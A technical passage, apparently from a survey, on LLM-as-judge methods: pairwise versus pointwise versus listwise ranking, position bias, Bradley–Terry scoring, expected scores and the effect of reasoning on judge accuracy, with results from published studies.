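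Feng and colleagues' data suggest that position bias is a larger problem than cycles. For each question, they counted how many of the 30 verdicts (15 pairs in both orders) would have to change to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed about 4.1 changes. About a quarter of the 15 pairs got contradictory verdicts when the order was swapped, and each of those needs at least one change, for a total of at least about 3.75. Conflicts among the other pairs added no more than about 0.3 changes per question. Self-contradicting pairs can hide some cycles, because they don't show which answer the judge prefers, but it still makes sense for a developer to address position bias first.

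A ranking without cycles can still be wrong, and it can change from run to run. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that shuffles the candidates at random and then judges every pair by that order. It never produces a cycle, but each run gives a different ranking. When they had three models prioritize people for homelessness services and emergency care, Llama was always the most consistent within a run, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. They recommend checking consistency both within and between runs before relying on a ranking.

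The usual way to handle cycles is to combine all the verdicts, which limits the influence of any one odd result. *Who can we trust?* describes two published variants, LLM-RankFusion, which merges the rankings of several models, and TrustJudge, which works with probabilities. The final ranking still has to contradict some of the judge's verdicts, and which ones may depend on the method.

### Tone, length and other distractions

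A judge can also be consistent and wrong. If it always prefers the longer answer, it will give the same verdict in both orders, and its preferences will never form a cycle. Two studies argue that pairwise prompts make this kind of error worse because they draw the judge's attention to whatever differs between the answers, including differences that shouldn't affect the verdict.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, as judges. The researchers first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred on MT-Bench, a set of 80 chatbot questions. A model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts, and the judges assessed the pair again. The preference switched to the rewritten answer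 in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but only 9% of cases with pointwise scores from 1 to 7. Pairwise comparison produced more switches for every judge and every style.

The switch rate alone doesn't show which method judges better, because people might also prefer the new version, and a judge that gave every answer a 4 would never switch. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which software could check which answer was better. They built 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and told the judges to assess only whether the answers followed the rules. The two larger judges evaluated an answer that followed all three rules and a more assertive one that broke some of them. The assertive tone sharply reduced pairwise accuracy, especially when the answer broke only one or two rules, while pointwise accuracy barely changed.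 This result is more convincing than the first, though it covers one narrow task and models far weaker than the strongest of December 2026.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compares pointwise and pairwise judging on ordinary and deliberately misleading answers. The misleading set, from the LLMBar benchmark, has 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks better. The ordinary set has 358 pairs of chatbot answers. People had already chosen the better answer in every pair, with no ties allowed. The pointwise judge used expected scores. The table shows how often the judge agreed with people.

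| Judge | Misleading pairs: pointwise | Misleading pairs: pairwise | Ordinary pairs: pointwise | Ordinary pairs: pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 89% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 90% | 94% |

Pointwise scoring did better on every misleading comparison and worse on every ordinary one. The gap on misleading pairs shrank from 16 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 points (six pairs) with GPT-4o, so misleading pairs may be less of a problem for stronger judges.

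The problem hasn't disappeared, though. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations behind wrong pairwise verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the weakness of the answer the judge then chose. Ebadian and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 models, which often identified a flaw but discounted it because the flawed proposal was more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to common practice. The language an answer is written in can also distract a judge. *Fairness or Fluency?* found that when the question was in English, most of its seven judges tended to favor an English answer over one in another language. The study didn't test pointwise scoring, so it doesn't show whether comparison makes this preference stronger.

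Supporters of comparison can fairly reply that pointwise scores resist distractions partly because they also miss real differences. On answers that followed the formatting rules equally well, Tripathi and colleagues' judges gave identical pointwise scores 85–93% of the time but declared a pairwise tie only 2–7% of the time. Ties were correct there, because the experiment made the answers equal, but pointwise judges also tie answers that aren't equal. On Jeong's ordinary pairs, comparison found differences that even expected scores had missed. It also caught more of the small flaws in Ebadian's proposals.

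Which effect is larger probably depends on the pool. Eight drafts from one model tend to share a tone, so a comparison has fewer differences in style to exaggerate. Answers from different writers vary more in style, and a writer who knows the judge's biases can exploit them. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots on MT-Bench more assertive, those chatbots rose sharply in the pairwise ranking, while the pointwise ranking changed much less.

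One remedy, which Jeong and colleagues call PrePair, is to have the judge analyze each answer alone before comparing them. On the misleading pairs, PrePair raised GPT-4o mini's pairwise accuracy from 68% to 78% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 36% to 54%, but it barely changed GPT-4o's. On MT-Bench, where answers are ordinary, it lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by about three points. Ebadian and colleagues similarly supplied separate reviews of the two proposals, which helped Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of hard pairs. In a large pool, the analyses add only modest work because a program can write each one once and reuse it in every comparison.

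### Counting wins

The simplest way to turn verdicts into scores is to count wins. Qin and colleagues give a candidate one point for each win and half a point for each tie, which is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule. With the cyclic verdicts above, Skinner and Pavlov each score 2, and Thorndike and Bandura each score 1.

Win counts need no fitting and no probabilities, and they always produce a result, even when the verdicts contain cycles. They can leave ties, as they do here. A program might break the tie at the top with the direct verdict, which favors Skinner. Qin and colleagues instead break ties by the order in which the search engine supplied the passages.

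Counting wins gives a win over a strong candidate the same weight as a win over a weak one. This is harmless in a round robin, where everyone faces the same opponents, but misleading if the program skips some pairs to save calls. A candidate that has met only weak opponents can then have more wins than a better one that has met stronger opponents.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model takes the strength of opponents into account. It gives each candidate i a positive strength, s_i, and assumes that the chance of beating candidate j is:

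P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

If Skinner wins three of four comparisons with Thorndike, the best estimate of his chance of beating Thorndike is 3/4. Setting s_Skinner / (s_Skinner + s_Thorndike) equal to 3/4 gives Skinner a strength three times Thorndike's, or odds of 3 to 1. The strengths could be 3 and 1 or 30 and 10, because only their ratio affects the probability.

With more than two candidates, a program looks for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. At that point, each candidate's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Rearranging this condition gives an update rule that the program repeats until the ratios settle:

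new s_i = W_i ÷ (the sum over opponents j of n_ij / (s_i + s_j))

W_i is the number of wins for candidate i, and n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. In the running example, every pair counts as one comparison, so n_ij is always 1.

All four strengths start at 1. Skinner has two wins, and each of his three opponents contributes 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 to the sum, so his new strength is 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33. Pavlov's is the same. Thorndike and Bandura have one win each, so theirs is 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67.

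The second round uses the new strengths. Skinner's sum is now 1/(1.33 + 1.33) for Pavlov plus 1/(1.33 + 0.67) for each of the other two, which comes to 1.375. His strength becomes 2 ÷ 1.375 = 1.45. The table shows the first three rounds.

| Round | Skinner and Pavlov | Thorndike and Bandura | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.57 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.54 | 2.8 |

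The ratio settles at 3, so the final scores can be written as 3, 3, 1 and 1. With these scores, Skinner should have half a win against Pavlov and three-quarters of a win against each of the others, which adds up to his actual two wins. The top two also won three of their four comparisons with the bottom two, which matches the odds of 3 to 1. Under the model, Skinner has a 75% chance of beating Bandura, so his actual loss in effect counts as an upset. The four scores don't show that the verdicts were as cyclic as four candidates allow, which is a good reason to report the number of cycles as well.

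In a round robin where every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry always ranks candidates in the same order as win counts. It also works when some pairs are compared more often than others, and the gap between two scores gives the odds that one candidate beats the other. Leaderboards often convert the strengths to Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a gap of about 191 points means odds of 3 to 1.

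Xu and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to rank 20 chatbots, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The usual method compared each chatbot with one fixed opponent. Replacing it with a round robin and Bradley–Terry scores raised the Spearman correlation with human rankings on Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964, and Kendall's from 0.821 to 0.863. The choice of opponents and the scoring changed at once, so the gain can't all be attributed to the Bradley–Terry model. A round robin also takes far more comparisons.

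### When a candidate wins everything

Now suppose that Skinner beats Bandura too. All six verdicts match the teachers' ranking, so there are no cycles, but the model no longer has a finite best-fitting score for Skinner. If his strength is 9 and each of the others has a strength of 1, his chance of winning all three comparisons is 73%. At a strength of 99 it is 97%, and raising his strength further always improves the fit.

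Regularization prevents this by pulling the scores toward one another. One simple form adds an imaginary half win for each side of every pair, so nobody has a perfect record. The scores for Skinner, Pavlov, Thorndike and Bandura are then about 5.6, 3.1, 1.8 and 1. If the program adds a tenth of a win instead, Skinner's score is about 77 times Bandura's. The same verdicts produce the same order in both cases, but the size of the gaps depends on the correction the developer chooses.

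The judge's probabilities can supply some of the missing information. Xu and colleagues count a verdict with a probability of 0.8 as 0.8 of a win for the preferred candidate and 0.2 of a win for the other. A narrow preference then has less effect than a confident one, and a candidate gets a perfect record only if the judge is certain that it wins every comparison.

### Whole orders

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to complete rankings. It fills a ranking one place at a time, and each remaining candidate's chance of coming next is its strength divided by the total strength of all the remaining candidates. Suppose Skinner and Pavlov each have a strength of 3, and Thorndike and the fourth candidate each have a strength of 1. Skinner comes first with probability 3/8, Pavlov then comes second with probability 3/5, and Thorndike then comes third with probability 1/2. Multiplying these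 gives about an 11% chance of the teachers' exact order. With only two candidates, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry's. A program can use the model to combine several rankings of the same candidates into a single set of scores.

### What the scores mean

All these scores are relative to the pool. Skinner's win count depends on which other names are in it, and adding a fifth name can shift the Bradley–Terry ratios among the first four. The strengths also have no natural zero point or unit, since multiplying them all by ten leaves each probability unchanged.

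A score of 3 therefore can't be compared with a fixed threshold or with a score from another question. Four names that fool most students could get the same scores, 3, 3, 1 and 1, as four that fool nobody. Adding the correct answer to every pool would give the scores a shared reference point only if the correct answers were equally convincing, but some are much better known than others.

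## Listwise prompting: the whole pool in one prompt

After a round robin, a program still has to turn the verdicts into a ranking. With a listwise prompt, the model writes the ranking itself. This is harder than making a single comparison, and the reply can go wrong in ways that an "A" or "B" can't.

### Scores or an order

The judge can return either a score for every candidate or the candidates in order. Suppose the prompt numbers the four psychologists: [1] Edward Thorndike, [2] B.F. Skinner, [3] Ivan Pavlov, [4] Albert Bandura. A request for scores might produce this:

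> Edward Thorndike: 60. B.F. Skinner: 80. Ivan Pavlov: 20. Albert Bandura: 70.

A request for an order would produce only the numbers:

> [2] > [4] > [1] > [3]

The order is shorter, but it doesn't show how far apart the candidates are. It would look the same if Bandura were one point behind Skinner or sixty. It usually doesn't allow ties, so a judge that rates two candidates equal still has to put one first. Like pairwise verdicts, an order also can't show that the whole pool is bad.

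Scores show how far apart the candidates are, but the judge writes them one after another, so each score can depend on the earlier ones. If the judge starts by giving Thorndike 90 out of 100, it can score Skinner at most ten points higher, and it can't go back and lower Thorndike's score. Similarly, a judge writing a ranking can't move a candidate it has placed too early. When Llama 3.3 wrote and scored its own wrong answers in one reply, Mozafari and colleagues found no significant correlation between an answer's place in the reply and its plausibility score. That makes a steady drift in scores down the list unlikely, but an early score could still raise or lower the next few.

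The bracketed order comes from RankGPT, a method for ranking search results introduced in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023). Its prompt describes the model as an assistant that ranks passages, then presents the numbered passages one at a time, as if in a conversation, with a prewritten acknowledgment from the model after each one. It ends by repeating the query, with instructions to rank the passages in descending order of relevance and return only the ranking.

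### Why seeing the pool helps

A listwise judge only has to score consistently within one call, and it can use the scale to separate the candidates in the prompt. The four psychologists come from a list of 20 candidates with 13 different scores, ranging from 5 to 80, and only 8 of the 190 pairs tie. For another question, about a snooker player's nickname, Mozafari and colleagues show that most candidates scored 1 when the model rated them alone, but the scores varied much more when it rated them in a list.

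*Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* suggests that lists might help because the model can compare passages directly, which brings out small differences, and because the passages together may help it understand the query. For example, if one draft reply mentions an exception to the refund policy, the judge can check whether the other seven missed it.

Some qualities of a candidate also depend on the other candidates in the pool. *ResLPO* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses ranking product reviews, where five good reviews may all make the same point. A pointwise judge could give all five the same high score and place a sixth review, with a different perspective, below them. A listwise judge can detect the repetition because all six reviews are in its prompt.

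Jiang and colleagues also measured how much this context adds. A fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored each review alone, and a small network then adjusted the scores using the whole list. The adjustment raised NDCG by only about 0.01, whether the list had 10 reviews or 50. But the reference scores came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rated each review on its own merits, so avoiding repetition could not improve a ranking's score, and the benefit for shoppers may be larger.

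### How much information an order carries

Ranking k candidates determines the order of all k(k − 1)/2 pairs among them. Shin, Chang and Nargesian (2026), whose *LISTK* system sorts database records by a plain-language criterion, therefore argue that listwise output carries more information per token than pairwise output.

The pairs aren't independent, though. If Skinner is above Bandura and Bandura is above Thorndike, Skinner must be above Thorndike, so the third comparison adds no information. Information theory measures a ranking's content in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely outcomes. There are k! orders of k candidates (k × (k − 1) × … × 1), and identifying one takes log₂(k!) bits.

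| Candidates | Pairs settled | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 45 | 21.8 |
| 20 | 190 | 61.1 |

A comparison without ties gives at most one bit of information, so even an ideal sorting procedure needs at least 62 comparisons to guarantee the order of 20 candidates. One listwise reply therefore replaces about 62 well-chosen comparisons, rather than all 190 possible pairs.

The calculation shows how much information a reply can contain, but not whether the ranking is right. A judge that copies the input order returns a complete ranking that contains no information about the candidates. One misplaced candidate can also put many pairs in the wrong order. If the judge puts the best of 20 candidates last, it gets 19 pairs wrong in one call, whereas a single wrong comparison in pairwise prompting affects only one pair.

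### When the input order changes the ranking

Position bias affects lists as well as pairs. In an early test, *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rerank the top 100 keyword search results for 43 queries. NDCG@10 was 0.66 when the passages were given in the search engine's order and 0.25 when they were shuffled. The keyword search alone scored 0.51, so reranking shuffled passages gave much worse results than not reranking at all.

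Models trained for ranking now lose far less accuracy when the input is shuffled. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several such models on ten search datasets. Shuffling lowered the average NDCG@10 of RankZephyr, a widely used open ranker with 7 billion parameters, from 0.511 to 0.498. The team also moved the relevant passage through each of 20 positions and found that the standard rankers did worse when it appeared late in the input.

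They propose two causes. Language models tend to attend less to distant text and more to the very first tokens. Also, a search engine has usually sorted the passages in the training data, with the relevant ones near the top, so a model can learn that early passages are better.

As with pairs, the bias can favor either end of the list. Bito, Ren and He (2026) had three small models rank movies and books for users based on each user's past choices (*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*). Llama 3.2 3B favored items late in the list.

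Bito and colleagues gave each model the same 25 items in 20 random orders. They read the rankings from the model's probabilities, not from generated text, so only the input order could change the result. The average Kendall correlation between two rankings of the same items was 0.58 to 0.70, depending on the model and dataset, which means that two rankings ordered 15–21% of pairs differently on average. These models have only 3 to 7 billion parameters, and stronger judges may well be more consistent. A developer can run the same test on any judge by shuffling a few pools and comparing the rankings.

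### Shuffling and averaging

With two candidates, a program can simply run both orders. Qin and colleagues point out that this is difficult for lists because there are so many possible orders, and 20 candidates have more than two quintillion. A program can instead try a few random orders and combine the results. Suppose three shuffles of the psychologists produce these rankings:

- Skinner, Bandura, Thorndike, Pavlov
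- Bandura, Skinner, Pavlov, Thorndike
- Skinner, Thorndike, Bandura, Pavlov

If first place earns three points, second place two and third place one, the totals are 8 for Skinner, 6 for Bandura, 3 for Thorndike and 1 for Pavlov. This is the Borda count again, and it takes three calls instead of one. When the judge returns scores, the program can average them directly.

Bito and colleagues tested this method and another that needs more model calls. In the second method, the judge picks the best item, the program removes it and reshuffles the rest, and the process repeats until the list is empty.

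| Method | Calls for 25 items | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 0.58–0.70 |
| Three shuffled orders, combined | 3 | 0.72–0.80 |
| Repeatedly pick the best and reshuffle | 25 | 0.76–0.83 |

Three calls produced most of the improvement. They can also run at the same time, while the 25 calls must run in sequence because each depends on the last. But the steadier rankings were hardly more accurate. Combining three orders changed NDCG@5 by between −0.005 and +0.013 across the six combinations of model and dataset.

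A method can improve accuracy at the top while making the rankings less stable. Bito and colleagues also tested STELLA, which estimates a judge's position bias and corrects for it. STELLA put a relevant item in the top five more often than any other method and, in the test where they measured this, gave the different input positions a more equal chance of reaching the top five. But its rankings from different shuffles were nearly unrelated, with a correlation below 0.13, probably because STELLA uses only the judge's first choice from each call, which provides little information about the other items. A developer who checks only whether early and late positions do equally well could miss this instability.

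Repeating a call without shuffling the candidates doesn't help with position bias either. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for solving abstract visual puzzles in which a judge reads all the candidate solutions in three separate runs, in the same order each time. The paper lists this fixed order as a known limitation. Three runs can average out randomness in the judge's replies, but not any advantage a candidate gets from its place in the list.

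Random shuffles may also put the same candidate near the top several times. Qiao and colleagues prepare balanced training data by shuffling the passages once, dividing them into groups and rotating the groups. Judging could use the same method. With 20 candidates in four groups of five, four calls would place every candidate in each quarter of the list once.

Their own remedy, DebiasFirst, trains the ranker on these balanced lists and gives more weight to otherwise rare movements between positions. After this training, shuffling the input lowered average NDCG@10 only from 0.524 to 0.520. The method requires extra training but adds no calls when the model is in use. Its results were slightly worse than RankZephyr's when the relevant passage was already among the first three.

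### Missing candidates and broken formats

A judge that writes a long list can leave candidates out, repeat them or refuse the task. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* counted these failures over 97 queries, each of which took about ten calls of up to 20 passages.

| Judge (2022–2023) | Omissions | Repeats | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 280 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 153 | 14 | 7 |
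| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

GPT-4 rarely omitted passages, but it sometimes declined to rank them because none seemed relevant. Smaller models had more basic trouble. When Qin and colleagues gave the RankGPT prompt to FLAN-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters, very few replies were usable. Some named a single passage, some listed the passages in numerical order and others could not be parsed. The improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 suggests that the strongest models of December 2026 should rarely omit passages from a pool of 20, but omissions are so easy to count that there's little reason not to check.

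Omissions can also go unnoticed. RankGPT adds missing passages to the end of the ranking in their original order. If the judge ranks only Skinner and Bandura and returns [2] > [4], the program adds 1 and 3 to produce [2] > [4] > [1] > [3]. This is the same as the full ranking above, although the judge never compared Thorndike with Pavlov. Qiao and colleagues warn that this repair may add to position bias, because it preserves part of the input order. A program should at least record how often it makes this repair.

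The wording of the prompt also matters. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation of Prompt Variations for Zero-shot LLM-based Rankers*, tried 288 listwise prompts on open models with up to 11 billion parameters. An instruction to use the [1] > [2] format appeared in 80% of the best listwise prompts, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance, since they tried only two output instructions. Phrases such as "please" and threats of punishment for mistakes had no clear effect. Wording sometimes mattered more than the choice between pointwise, pairwise and listwise ranking, so comparisons that use only one prompt per strategy may be misleading.

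The simplest remedy is to check every reply and ask again if it fails. Mozafari and colleagues check that the list has the right number of answers, that there are no duplicates and that every score is between 0 and 100. After a failure, their program raises the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, by 0.1 and tries again. Without some such change, the model might return the same broken list. Retries add few calls if failures are rare. If 5% of replies fail each time, each pool takes about 1.05 calls on average.

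Some providers also let developers enforce a schema, a fixed template for the output. The software then blocks any token that would break the template. A schema that requires one score for each named candidate prevents omissions and repeats without adding calls. A ranking is harder to constrain because the set of identifiers the judge may still use shrinks each time it writes one. Neither a schema nor a validity check can detect bad scores in a well-formed list.

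### Round numbers and the rest of the pool

All 20 psychologists got scores that are multiples of five. Mozafari and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 2025 dataset, for which Llama 3.3 scored 100,000 wrong answers in lists of ten. The scores they calculated from pairwise comparisons had decimals and looked more precise, but that precision comes partly from the fitted formula, so it isn't evidence that the scores are more accurate.

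Rounding scores to multiples of five does less damage in a list than in separate calls, as long as the judge spreads its scores. There are 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100, which is enough to separate ten candidates but not 50. Averaging scores over several shuffles of the list can also break ties. For example, a candidate that scores 80, 75 and 80 averages 78.3, which puts it below one that scores 80 every time.

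A more serious limitation is that each score depends on the rest of the pool. Mozafari and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 for ten candidate answers to the question "What is the most popular attraction in Alaska?", where the expected answer is Denali National Park. The wrong answers got fairly even plausibility scores when the prompt told the model to leave Denali out, but dropped sharply when the prompt allowed Denali, which scored 100. Their measure of how evenly the scores are spread fell from 0.99 to 0.75, out of a maximum of 1. This is a single example, and part of the fall comes from Denali's own score, but they found the pattern important enough to exclude the correct answer from their lists.

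For a quiz writer who keeps every wrong answer scoring above 50, such a shift could change the whole selection, even though the answers are just as tempting as before. Updates also take more computation because the scores depend on the pool. Jiang and colleagues note that a new product review may require the judge to process the entire list again.

### Longer lists

Jiang and colleagues tested how list length affects accuracy by having fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B rank 10, 20, 30 or 50 product reviews. The table gives the models' NDCG scores alongside those of a standard keyword-matching formula.

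| Reviews in the list | Listwise | Pointwise | Keyword matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.918 | 0.853 |
| 20 | 0.627 | 0.868 | 0.703 |
| 30 | 0.612 | 0.845 | 0.594 |
| 50 | no complete ranking | 0.801 | 0.517 |

Every method scored lower on longer lists, even keyword matching, which doesn't read the reviews as a list, so some of the decline comes from the measure and the harder task. The listwise model, however, scored well above keyword matching with 10 reviews but below it with 20, and with 50 it couldn't reliably include every review.

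This collapse is more a warning about small models than evidence of a general limit. The listwise model was also a baseline in a paper proposing a competing method, so it may not have been tuned as carefully as it could have been. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* found no such collapse when it gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 20, 40, 60 or 80 passages per prompt. NDCG@10 was 0.671 with 20 passages and between 0.650 and 0.656 with more, a small difference for 43 queries. Many search systems use about 20 passages per prompt anyway and slide that window through a longer list.

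Short lists are easier to complete, but they don't remove position bias. In tests by Bito and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B favored late positions with 15 items as well as with 25 and 50.

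## Reading a score from the output, and how much the judge should write

Whichever strategy a developer uses, a program has to read a score or a preference from the judge's output, using either the text alone or the probabilities the judge assigns to tokens. The developer also has to decide whether the judge should give its reasoning before its verdict. The two choices interact, because an explanation changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow it.

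### The written score and the expected score

Suppose a judge rates two draft replies from 1 to 9, with these probabilities for the score:

| | p(6) | p(7) | p(8) | Written score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 7 | 6.6 |
| Draft B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 | 7.3 |

The judge normally writes the most likely score (the mode), which is 7 for both drafts, so they tie. The expected score is the mean, Σ k·p(k), where p(k) is the probability of score k. It is 6 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.6 = 6.6 for Draft A and 7 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.3 = 7.3 for Draft B, so a program that uses the expected score can send Draft B.

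*TrustJudge* (2025) describes taking the mode as a loss of information, but the mean loses some too. An answer certain to get a 5 has the same mean score as one equally likely to get a 1 or a 9.

Yes/no verdicts work the same way. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the total probability of all the tokens that express a yes by the total for yes and no. The paper also notes that one commercial service returns only the 20 most likely tokens. Those can include every score from 1 to 9 but not every score from 0 to 100, so an expected score on the longer scale may leave out some unlikely values.

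### Mode and mean in four judges

Wang and colleagues compared the two readings with GPT-4o and three small open models as judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained for judging. They tested on 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters all agreed. The judges scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, scored two answers in one prompt, or just named the better of two. The researchers ran both kinds of pairwise prompt with the answers in each order.

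The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. These comparisons share judges and data, so they are weaker evidence than 120 separate experiments, but some of the gains were large. The table shows pointwise accuracy on RewardBench when the judges wrote no explanation.

| Judge | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% |
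| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Most of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs. A tie counts as half right, but the expected score picked the right answer in 72% of those pairs. This adds about 3.7 percentage points to accuracy (0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50)), nearly all of GPT-4o's improvement. A finer scale did not help, since GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often with a 99-point scale than with a nine-point one.

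Penalizing uncertainty gave a small further gain. Wang and colleagues lowered each expected score according to how far the judge's lower scores fell below it, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% and Llama's from 79.3% to 79.9%.

GPT-4o did best on RewardBench when it only named the better answer, with 90.5% accuracy when the program used its probabilities and 89.7% when it used only the text. The results also support averaging a pair's probabilities across both orders of the answers. In one test where Llama explained its verdicts and could declare a tie, combining its two finished verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy, while averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner gave 73.1%.

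### Probabilities in a list

A program can also read probabilities from a ranking. Suppose the judge is about to name the first-place answer and gives Skinner a probability of 0.6 and Bandura 0.3. The chance that Skinner ranks above Bandura is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.67. Wang and colleagues average these ratios over successive places until the judge has named one of the two.

They tested this only with GPT-4o, on lists of six or seven answers from three datasets: Nectar, RM-Bench and MT-Bench. The mean had a clearly lower squared error than the mode every time, so it is worth using when the size of a preference matters. But in nine comparisons of accuracy, the mode was ahead in six and the mean in two, all by less than a point, and one was a tie. They write in their abstract that the mean beats the mode in listwise judging too, which is true of calibration but not of accuracy.

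The prompt made more difference. GPT-4o either wrote the ranking directly or first compared every pair within the same reply.

| Dataset | Ranking written directly | Ranking written after comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 86.1% | 82.2% |
| RM-Bench | 69.9% | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | 86.8% | 83.7% |

The Nectar labels came from GPT-4o's own pairwise verdicts, so the other two rows are better evidence. On MT-Bench, the direct ranking also beat GPT-4o's pointwise scores, which reached 83.2%. However, the direct ranking had more position bias than the other listwise outputs.

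### What a short explanation does

The extra comparisons may have hurt for the same reason that explanations often did. This table gives RewardBench accuracy using the judges' probabilities, with and without a short explanation before the verdict.

| Judge | Scores one answer | Scores two answers | Names the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% → 88.0% | 87.1% → 87.6% | 88.6% → 90.5% |
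| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% → 79.3% | 72.1% → 76.8% | 74.2% → 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8% → 72.1% | 68.1% → 71.0% | 63.9% → 59.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6% → 75.2% | 70.5% → 70.8% | 69.7% → 48.8% |

Every judge scored answers better without writing an explanation first, though some differences were tiny. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the narrower distribution of scores after an explanation. On the 1–9 scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise scores averaged about 0.3 points with an explanation and 0.8 without one.

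Suppose a judge is about equally likely to give an answer a 6 or an 8. If its explanation happens to start with a weakness, the rest may follow from that, and the judge ends up giving the 6 a probability of 0.95. Another run might have started with a strength and ended at 8. The uncertainty now appears as variation between runs, instead of in the probabilities from a single run. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. When they reasoned and answered again with their earlier answer in view, their apparent confidence rose to nearly 100%. Reasoning that leads strongly toward one answer has a milder version of this effect, even if it never states the answer.

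Removing the judge's explanation helps mainly when the program reads the score probabilities. For pointwise scoring on RewardBench, it raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the expected score but only 1.4 points with the most likely score.

Small judges that had to name the better answer did worse when they didn't write an explanation, probably because a single letter left no room to work out the comparison. Having them write two scores instead recovered much of the loss. With only a letter, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, well below chance, so it may also have mishandled the letter-only format.

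A developer who needs an explanation for users can ask for the score first, so that the explanation can't affect it. Wang and colleagues point out that the explanation will then justify the score already written and won't reflect the alternatives. They tried only one explanation prompt per setting, and none of their judges was a reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering).

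### Judges trained to reason

Results differ for reasoning models. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran small Qwen3 models on RewardBench pairs with their reasoning mode on and off. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised accuracy from 77% to 96% on mathematics and code and from 60% to 79% on difficult chat answers, but by only one point on ordinary chat. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers changed rose from 83% to 91%. On safety, however, a detailed rubric without reasoning reached 95% accuracy, compared with 88% for reasoning.

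Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, also found that reasoning helped most in mathematics and code, and little or not at all on safety and knowledge questions. Overall, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B from 82.2% to 87.9% but took about six times as many tokens as the non-reasoning mode, which also wrote a short explanation. Jayarao and colleagues reported that reasoning took less than twice the computation for their 4-billion-parameter model, perhaps because their measure includes the work of reading the prompt.

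Training a model specifically to judge can help more. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train Llama judges to reason before choosing between two answers. RewardBench accuracy rose from 69.5% to 85.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 85.4% to 93.3% for the 70-billion one. The smaller judge's outputs settled at about 500 tokens for a pair, and a pointwise version wrote 300 to 400. The training also taught the models what to look for, so the gain can't be attributed to the written reasoning alone. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained judges to run code while reasoning, which improved on other reasoning judges by up to 6.4% pointwise and 7.7% pairwise.

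These results reverse the earlier finding for tasks where the judge has to check something. But they don't show that reasoning beats an expected score, because the scores for judges without reasoning came from their written verdicts. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such verdicts understate what a judge can do without reasoning, at least in pointwise scoring.

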